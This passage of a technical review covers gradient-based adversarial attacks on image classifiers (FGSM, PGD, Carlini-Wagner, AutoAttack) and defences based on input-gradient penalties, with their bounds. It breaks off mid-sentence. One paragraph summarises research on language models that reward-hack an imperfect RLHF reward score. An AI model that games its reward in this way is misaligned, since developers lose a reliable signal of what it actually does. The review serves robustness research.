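# Gradient-norm penalties and attacker cost as defences against adversarial attacks

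## Gradient-guided attacks and how their success and cost are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Most methods for finding such a change use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. During training, a developer computes how the loss responds to each model parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the loss's response to each pixel to adjust the pixels and increase the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is called the input gradient.

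Two families of defence start from this fact. Some developers add a gradient-norm penalty to the training loss. This term grows with the size of the input gradient, so training favours models whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly. Others accept that harmful inputs exist and try to make them harder to find. Judging either approach requires knowing what attackers compute and what the published success figures measure.

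### Norms and the perturbation budget

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures of how much an attack changes an image, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel, but none of them by much, while an ℓ2 limit allows either larger changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

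The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move by at most eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and moving every value by eight levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by a little over two levels.

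Evaluators choose these thresholds so that the true label should stay the same for a human viewer, though Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly. A model that resists attacks in one norm may still fail in another, so *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks each model in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

### Two ways to pose the attack

An optimisation-based attack solves one of two problems, which Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, put side by side:

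- fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ

Here x is the original input and L is the loss. The fixed-budget problem suits gradient methods, but its result applies to only one perturbation size, so it can miss an attack that would succeed with a slightly larger change. Its objective is also only to raise the loss, which may not cause an error. The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is what a defender wants to know. It is harder to solve because the predicted label changes abruptly, leaving the attacker without a useful gradient.

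The cheapest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works needs only arithmetic. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the output by εmn, and n can be very large while ε stays tiny. At 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the many small shifts add up to 96 times the average weight. A neural network is not linear, so FGSM trusts a straight-line forecast of the loss, and the gap between that forecast and the true loss is the linearisation error. The forecast was good enough on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits: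 with ε = 0.25, one step made a standard network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search normally starts from a random point inside the budget. For several images they restarted it 100,000 times, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD. They granted that isolated, far worse points might exist where gradient methods do not reach.

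The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same search. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget. With the seven PGD steps they used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut the MNIST error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result overstates the protection, because Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained this way overfits to the one-step examples and has no resistance to PGD.

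*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation, measured by ℓ2 norm, that changes a model's label. If a two-class model classifies an input x by the sign of a linear function f with weights w, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies along w at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a neural network, the attack replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, and repeats until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 12% and 0.18 seconds for FGSM. An older optimisation method reached 2.4% but needed more than 50 seconds per image.

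Carlini and Wagner folded the awkward constraint into the objective. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( A(x′) − T(x′), −κ )

T is the logit of the wrong class the attacker is aiming for (logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities), and A is the largest logit of any other class. The attack has succeeded when f is zero or below, and a positive κ sets a wider margin. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the smallest c that still works tends to give the smallest perturbation. Finding that c took 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target, although most runs came close to their optimum within 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. On the same network, the quality of the resulting examples differed by a factor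 of three between the best version and the worst, which was cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

### What the attacker can see

All of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and computes the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so the attack depends heavily on what those outputs contain.

In a score-based attack, the model returns a probability or logit for every class. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly in m random directions and recording how the scores respond, which takes m + 1 queries per estimate. Alternatively, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up.

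A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label and must search for the boundary between classes, usually with more queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that this setting matters most in practice because deployed systems rarely expose confidence scores.

Transfer attacks need no search on the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples on another model, often a substitute, as *Back in Black* (2021) describes, and relies on different models tending to make the same mistakes. How well this works depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under white-box PGD with seven steps. PGD examples built on an independently trained copy lowered its accuracy to 64.2%, and examples built on a version with ordinary training lowered it to 86.0%.

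### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, and an evaluator who picks them badly makes a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy goes flat when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and computer arithmetic then rounds its gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces exactly this state without changing a single decision. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

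- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls
- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn; DLR divides one gap between logits by another, so a common factor cancels
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same number of classes
- Square Attack, a score-based random search that uses no gradient and stops at 5,000 queries

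An image counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds. With the settings above, an image that survives has withstood 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

For 48 of 49 models from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treat it as the reference test. Croce and Hein themselves asked only that it become the minimum test for any new defence. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. It bars models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because these features often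 hinder the standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. This matters for a system that runs a detector before the classifier, although the detector does not make the classifier itself any more accurate.

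### Success rate, distance and cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works, and attackers usually skip images that the model already misclassifies. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attack success rate is therefore about 48% when those images are skipped, although the network misclassifies 54% of all test images under attack.

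Both figures hold for one budget. The mean of the minimum perturbations looks like a fuller summary, but the two can part company. In this invented example, ten images each have a known minimum perturbation, in units of 1/255:

| Model | Minimum perturbation of each image | Mean | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
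| Defended | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 15 | 6 | 10% | 30% | 90% |

The defence triples the mean distance. It is excellent against an attacker limited to 2/255, but against one limited to 8/255 it saves only one image in ten. The mean is also sensitive to outliers. If the last image needed 105 units instead of 15, the defended mean would rise to 15 without changing any success rate in the table. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet results resemble this invented example. Their stronger penalty raised the mean ℓ2 perturbation from 0.55 to 1.75, while error under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 fell only from 98.94% to 95.93%.

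Attacker cost is the number of gradient steps, queries or, commonly for attacks on language models, floating-point operations that the search uses. Every success rate should be reported with this cost because the result depends on it. The same Mądry network kept 56.1% accuracy against one step of FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. A step count alone can still mislead, because PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving and further steps add little to the test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) addresses both problems by fixing the total number of forward and backward passes through the model, dividing them among several minimum-norm attacks, and plotting robust accuracy at every perturbation budget as one curve. Defenders also need computation for thorough tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and attacks only a quarter of the CIFAR test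 images to save computation, and its accuracies are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

### Fewer adversarial examples, or better hidden ones

The minimum adversarial perturbation is a property of the model, but the figure in a results table is the smallest perturbation an attack found, which can only be equal or larger. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof. This means a defence can improve its reported results either by pushing adversarial examples beyond the perturbation budget or by leaving them where they are and making them harder to find. Mądry and colleagues include both possibilities when they ask how to train a model that has no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily".

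In Croce and Hein's measurements, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 44.75% accuracy against APGD on cross-entropy and 44.04% against all of AutoAttack, so the three further attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.71 percentage points. A model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 kept 89.48% against the same APGD attack but 0.00% once the attacker switched to the DLR loss, so every image it classified correctly had an adversarial example within 8/255. This is gradient masking, in which gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial examples remain nearby. Making adversarial examples harder to find could still be useful if they stayed hard to find for every attacker. Mądry and colleagues compare their reliance on gradient-limited attackers to the assumption in cryptography that an adversary has bounded computing time. In Pang and colleagues' model,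 however, changing the loss function was enough to find the adversarial examples.

A gradient-norm penalty could in principle do either, so the evidence for it needs care. A different method shares its name. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. They train language models against an imperfect reward score, which a model can learn to raise without doing what its developers want. The penalty steers training towards flat optima, where a small change to the weights hardly alters the result, and they argue that the reward score is more accurate there. The parameter gradient has one entry per weight and describes how training would change the model, unlike the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel and describes what an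 attacker can do to a finished model. Their argument concerns flatness in the weights and gives no bound on the effect of altering the input.

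## What a small input gradient guarantees

A gradient-norm penalty relies on the loss being almost linear very close to an image. There, the input gradient shows roughly how much a small change to the pixels can raise the loss, so if the gradient is small, no small change should raise it much. But this linear approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and attackers usually have a budget of several pixel levels. The protection therefore depends on the size of the gradient and on how far from the image the approximation still holds.

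### The dual norm

For a perturbation δ, the forecast rise in the loss is g · δ, where g is the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). This is the sum over all pixel values of the change times the matching gradient entry. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes this sum largest. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best choice is the FGSM step. Each gradient entry gᵢ then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and these contributions add up to ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along g, and the forecast rise is ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the value whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude, and the forecast rise is ε‖g‖∞.

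All three cases follow one rule:

max { g · δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε } = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Mathematicians call the q-norm the dual of the p-norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the rule as a lemma about the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses it as the basic explanation of adversarial examples. The rule implies that the right gradient penalty is on the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and on the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks.

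The rule also shows why adversarial perturbations raise the loss much more than random noise does. If every gradient entry of a CIFAR-10 image has the same size m, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 raises the forecast loss by about 96m, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 typically changes it by 1.7m, because most of the contributions cancel.

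The choice of norm mattered less in practice than the rule suggests. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient stayed almost exactly proportional, so a penalty on either lowered both.

### The penalty as one-step adversarial training

If a developer trains only on images perturbed by the best single step, the loss on each image is, to first order, L(x) + ε‖g‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) derive the gradient-norm penalty this way in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images averages the two losses and gives L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗. Training on clean and FGSM images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, therefore approximates an ℓ1 penalty with weight ε/2. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 version,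 called double backpropagation, in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, before the study of adversarial examples began.

The two kinds of training differ by the linearisation error, so they should give similar results at small budgets but increasingly different ones as the budget grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the agreement on CIFAR-10 by training copies of one small convolutional network with each penalty and each kind of one-step training, at many strengths. The curves for gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability nearly coincided. Their test attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels, a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

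Many implementations penalise the square of the gradient norm instead. Finlay and Oberman derive the square by replacing the attacker's fixed budget, which allows any perturbation up to size ε at no cost and forbids larger ones, with a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2s). The attacker can then use a perturbation of any size, but larger ones cost more, and s sets the scale. A perturbation of size r raises the forecast loss by at most r‖g‖∗ and has a cost of r²/(2s). The attacker's best net gain is (s/2)‖g‖∗², reached at r = s‖g‖∗.

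The loss may also curve upwards and exceed the forecast. If that excess is at most ½Cr², where C is the largest curvature, the attacker's net gain is at most

(λ/2)‖g‖∗², with λ = s/(1 − sC)

provided that s is smaller than 1/C. (The paper gives the excess as Cr², but its value of λ requires the factor of one half.) A developer needs to know neither s nor C, and simply tunes λ. The squared penalty concentrates on the images where the model is steepest, because doubling the gradient quadruples the penalty. The unsquared penalty only doubles.

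### Two lower bounds on the minimum perturbation

The argument so far concerns the loss, but a defender wants to know how far away the nearest error is. Finlay and Oberman connect the two with a loss ℓ that equals the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This loss is negative when the model is right and reaches ℓ₀ = 0 at the point of error. The loss gap, ℓ₀ − ℓ(x), is therefore the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong score.

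Their simpler bound uses the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the input space. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can raise the loss by at most L‖δ‖, and an attack has to raise it by the whole gap, so every adversarial perturbation satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L

This holds without any approximation but is usually far too pessimistic, since one steep spot anywhere lowers the bound for every image.

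The other bound uses the gradient at the image itself and adds an allowance for the linearisation error. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds the straight-line forecast, over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. Within that distance, the forecast rise is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ and the excess is at most ω(ε). If the two together do not exceed the gap, the attacker cannot cross the boundary from inside that distance. The minimum adversarial perturbation is therefore at least ε whenever

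(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ ≥ ε

Three conditions together make this bound large:

- The loss gap is large. Ordinary training takes care of this by lowering the loss.
- The gradient is small, which is what the penalty aims at.
- The linearisation error ω(ε) is small. An exactly computed gradient penalty does not act on it directly.

A smaller gradient doesn't help if the gap between the scores shrinks by the same factor. For example, dividing all of a model's scores by ten divides both the gradient and the gap by ten, so the same adversarial examples still fool the model.

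If an image has a loss gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, the estimated minimum perturbation, ignoring the linearisation error, is 2/100 = 0.02. Halving the gradient norm to 50 doubles the estimate to 0.04. If ω(0.03) is 0.5, the bound gives (2 − 0.5)/50 = 0.03, so the model is safe up to 0.03. The bound guarantees nothing beyond that, because ω can only grow with distance. If these are ℓ∞ distances, an attack at 8/255, or about 0.0314, is below the estimate of 0.04 but just above the guaranteed distance, so the bound does not rule it out.

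Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a version for smooth models in which curvature takes the place of ω. For a two-class model, the minimum perturbation is at least R if the gap is at least R times the sum of the gradient norm and RK/2, where K is the largest curvature within distance R of the image. In the example above, a curvature of about 1,111 produces exactly the excess of 0.5 at distance 0.03. Holding the gap at 2 and the curvature at that value while the gradient shrinks gives these figures:

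| Gradient norm | Linear estimate | Guaranteed distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.060 |

Each halving of the gradient doubles the linear estimate but adds only about 0.012 to the guarantee, and even a gradient of zero guarantees no more than 0.06. Past some point, further protection has to come from lower curvature, so some defences also penalise curvature.

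Most image classifiers are not smooth because they use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network is therefore made of linear pieces, with abrupt changes of slope where they meet. Finlay and Oberman point out that the loss can rise steeply a tiny distance from an image where its gradient is small. Their ω still covers this case because its definition does not require a second derivative.

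Neither L nor ω can be computed exactly for a network of realistic size. Estimating both from samples, by fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values, gave a bound that failed on some test images. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient in the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the whole input space. A distance calculated from estimated values is therefore only a heuristic, even though the inequality is a theorem.

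### How far the straight-line forecast holds

The most direct evidence on the linearisation error comes from those estimates. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, Finlay and Oberman estimated ω as 1.80 for an undefended network and 0.02 for one with a strong squared-ℓ2 penalty. The mean gradient norm fell from 3.05 to 0.35. Their scores are probabilities, so the loss gap cannot exceed 1, and with an ω of 1.80 the bound cannot guarantee robustness at that distance for any image. With the penalty, an image with an average gradient needs a gap of only about 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. The true values of ω are probably higher, though, because a sample can easily miss the worst perturbation.

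*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses a separate error term for each image instead of the worst case over all images, and finds that this error falls as training uses stronger attacks. This suggests that defences that make a model robust also make its loss closer to linear.

A more recent measurement is less encouraging about ordinary networks. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for a classifier or another system to use. An encoder's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every pixel value, and it gives a linear forecast of how the embedding will move when the pixels change. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared this forecast with the actual movement along 2,048 random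 directions per image, at 17 distances. They recorded the distance at which the squared length of the movement first differed from the forecast by about 10%, or the average cosine between the actual and forecast movements fell below 0.9.

The tests covered seven encoders: three trained on labelled images (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16), two trained on images without labels (DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T), and two trained on images with captions (CLIP and SigLIP 2). Distances are in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0–255 scale. The median distance at which an encoder departed from the forecast was 0.05 gray levels for CLIP and 0.31 for DINOv2, with the other five in between. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers already changes an image by about 0.29 gray levels. A perturbation that uses the full ImageNet budget, usually 4/255, measures four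 gray levels, which is 13 to 80 times the median departure distance.

The forecast failed at even smaller distances along the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest movement. In four of the seven encoders, the median distance at which it failed was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest distance in the experiment. In the other three, the median was 4 to 12 times smaller than along random directions.

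The sign of the forecast error matters as much to the bound as its size, because ω counts only the amount by which the loss exceeds the forecast. Along the most sensitive direction, the embedding moved much less than forecast. At about one gray level, the squared length of the movement was at most 3.2% of the forecast, so the length was at most 18%. Along random directions, the embedding moved farther than forecast at intermediate distances, where the squared length peaked at 1.3 to 8 times the forecast, and less far than forecast at larger distances. An attacker would not pick a random direction, and along the most sensitive direction the error is safe because the forecast was too high.

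These measurements are of embeddings, though, not losses, and whether the label changes depends on the direction an embedding moves as well as the distance. Szymkowiak and colleagues come closer to measuring the quantity in the bound with DeepFool, whose first step goes 2% farther than the distance at which a linear approximation places the nearest class boundary. If the approximation were exact, that step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, and the median change in the score difference was 66% to 94% of the predicted change. For most images, the linear estimate of the minimum perturbation was therefore too small along the step's direction. This is reassuring for a defender who relies on the estimate, but there could still be a closer adversarial example in another direction.

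Adversarial training did not reliably extend the range of the forecast. In ResNet-50 networks trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, the median departure stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, about the same as without adversarial training. The movement predicted by the Jacobian shrank by a factor of about 1,700 in squared length, or about 41 in length. But the actual movement peaked at 658 times the forecast in squared length, compared with 2.6 times without adversarial training. Combining these medians gives a rough estimate that the peak movement per unit of perturbation fell by a factor of 2.6 in length, far less than the predicted 41. The peak for the most heavily trained network lies at 37 gray levels, well outside normal budgets, so the gain for realistic attacks may be larger.

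Training with ℓ∞ budgets gave a different result. For ResNet-50, the median departure was 0.23 gray levels without adversarial training. It doubled to 0.46 at a budget of 1/255, then fell to 0.43 at 2/255, 0.38 at 4/255 and 0.09 at 8/255. Training at 4/255 slightly more than tripled the median for ConvNeXt-T, to 0.42, and for ViT-S/16, to 0.77. Every median stayed below one gray level.

This seems to contradict *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), which found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks stay close to their straight-line forecast across the whole training budget. But Roth and colleagues report the absolute distance between the forecast and the actual features, while Szymkowiak and colleagues divide that distance by the size of the forecast. An error of 0.1 is 10% of a predicted movement of 1 but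 400% of a predicted movement of 0.025, so a network's absolute error can shrink while its relative error does not. The term ω in the bound is an absolute error, so the short departure distances do not refute the bound, but they do show that the forecast cannot be assumed accurate at ordinary budgets.

### Why iterative attacks may get around the penalty

Roth and colleagues also argue that a penalty on the input gradient cannot in general protect against attacks that take many steps. They consider the Jacobian of the logits, which describes to first order how each class score responds to each pixel. The power method is a standard way to find the input direction that moves the logits farthest for a given perturbation size. It sends a trial perturbation forward through the Jacobian, sends the resulting change in the logits backward to get a better perturbation, and repeats. An iterative attack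 makes the same forward and backward passes, and Roth and colleagues found in their experiments that adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the most sensitive directions.

The input gradient comes from a single backward pass, which differentiates one combination of logits, with weights set by the loss at the clean image. An attacker may be able to change a different combination more easily. A penalty on the gradient may therefore make the first combination less sensitive to the input while leaving a more sensitive one unchanged.

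An invented three-class example shows how this can happen even when the logits are linear. The correct class leads class B by 2 and class C by 5. A perturbation of unit length can reduce the lead over B by 10 or, in a separate direction, the lead over C by 100. The nearest error is therefore in class C, at a distance of 5/100 = 0.05, while B is 0.2 away. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its current probability, which is about 12% for B and 0.6% for C. B then contributes 1.2 to the gradient and C only 0.6, even though C is closer. The gradient norm is about 1.3, and an estimate that uses it together with the cross-entropy loss puts the nearest error at about 0.4, eight times the true distance. As an iterative attack moves towards C, the slope of the loss increases with each step.

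The formal result behind this argument is an equivalence. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training with iterative attacks is the same as penalising the largest response of the logits to any perturbation of unit size. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The whole perturbation budget lies inside one linear piece of the ReLU network, so that the Jacobian is constant.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, instead of cross-entropy.
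- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step discards the previous position and follows only the newest direction.

They expect the equivalence to hold approximately wherever the Jacobian changes little. It changed a lot in the supervised encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured. From about 0.3 gray levels along a random direction onwards, the embedding's rate of change had less than half its original alignment with the starting rate. Those were ordinary networks, and the Jacobian may change less in adversarially trained ones.

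The argument against gradient penalties assumes less than the theorem does, because it requires only that the loss weight the wrong combination of logits. How often this happens is an empirical question. It cannot happen in a locally linear network with two classes, because only the difference between the two logits affects the label, and the input gradient points in the direction that changes that difference fastest. The direction to which the network is most sensitive can also be harmless, for instance if moving along it raises all the logits by the same amount. The paper's main experiments compare ordinary training, adversarial training and two penalties on the network's largest response, but include no network trained with an input-gradient penalty.

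Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did train networks with gradient penalties, and against iterative PGD attacks these networks showed the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks adversarially trained with seven-step PGD. The likely explanation is that the attack budget was only 1.3 levels, at which a single step is nearly as effective as several. This fits Finlay and Oberman's finding that their penalty did slightly worse than adversarial training at 2/255 and fell much further behind at 8/255. The objection from iterative attacks thus seems weak for very small perturbations but serious at the budgets that benchmarks use.

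### Larger images have larger gradients

A penalty also has to counteract the tendency of gradients to grow with the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this by accounting for how developers initialise weights. The usual rule makes a typical starting weight proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing or fading across layers. The sizes of n such weights add up to a total proportional to √n, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and the predicted damage from an ℓ∞ attack both grow with √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a standard ImageNet crop has 150,528, so the ImageNet network should start with a gradient norm about seven times as large. For the same loss gap, its linear estimate of the minimum perturbation would be about one seventh as large.

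They prove this for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU units, and the growth rate does not depend on how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the weights are random, have mean zero and the usual variance, and are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. These assumptions describe an untrained network, and training breaks them. The theorems also don't cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers and include many standard image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the theoretical work on gradients in random convolutional networks.

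The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The copies add no information, and a network could undo the enlargement by averaging them, so the task does not get harder. After training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, so the growth is not inevitable, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at about the point where it stopped.

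In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images as training went on, and the gap was wider for larger inputs. Training after the training loss had reached its minimum sometimes still improved test accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness. A gradient-norm penalty acts only at the training images, so a small penalty term at the end of training is no evidence that the gradient is small at a new image. To use the bound, a developer has to compute the gradient for each image that the model classifies.

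## How gradient and curvature penalties are trained

To shrink the input gradient, a gradient-norm penalty requires calculating how each weight affects that gradient. This means taking the derivative of a derivative, which ordinary training never does, and it can at least double the computation needed for training. Much of the research on these penalties has therefore focused on reducing this computation. Researchers have also looked for a better quantity to penalise.

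### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation computes the penalty and its effect on the weights exactly. They used it with a squared-error loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to cross-entropy and tested it as a defence. They minimise

L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one image, a training step goes as follows:

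1. Run the image through the network, compute the loss L, and store the intermediate values.
2. Apply the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels to get the input gradient g. Keep a record of this calculation too, because it uses the network's weights.
3. Square the entries of g, add them up, multiply by λ, and add the result to L.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights, going back through both the recorded gradient calculation and the original forward pass. Then update the weights.

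The last step needs second derivatives because g is already a first derivative. The derivative of ‖g‖₂² with respect to the weights w is 2(∂g/∂w)ᵀg, where ∂g/∂w is a matrix with one entry for every pair of a pixel value and a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with ten million weights, that is about 31 billion entries. Backpropagation computes the product (∂g/∂w)ᵀg directly, so the software never builds the matrix.

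A model with a single weight w shows the effect of the extra term. Let the loss be ½(wx − y)², with x = 1, y = 1 and w = 2. The loss is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to w is 1. The input gradient is w(wx − y) = 2, so the squared norm is 4, and its derivative with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (2wx − y) = 12. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 1.2 to the original derivative of 1, so the optimiser lowers w more than twice as fast. The squared norm is zero at w = 1, where the prediction is correct, but also at w = 0, where the output doesn't depend on the input. Too strong a penalty can therefore make a model less sensitive to its input at the expense of accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez limited this by considering only values of λ that kept at least 97% of the normal accuracy on validation images.

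For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used double backpropagation to train a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with the loss

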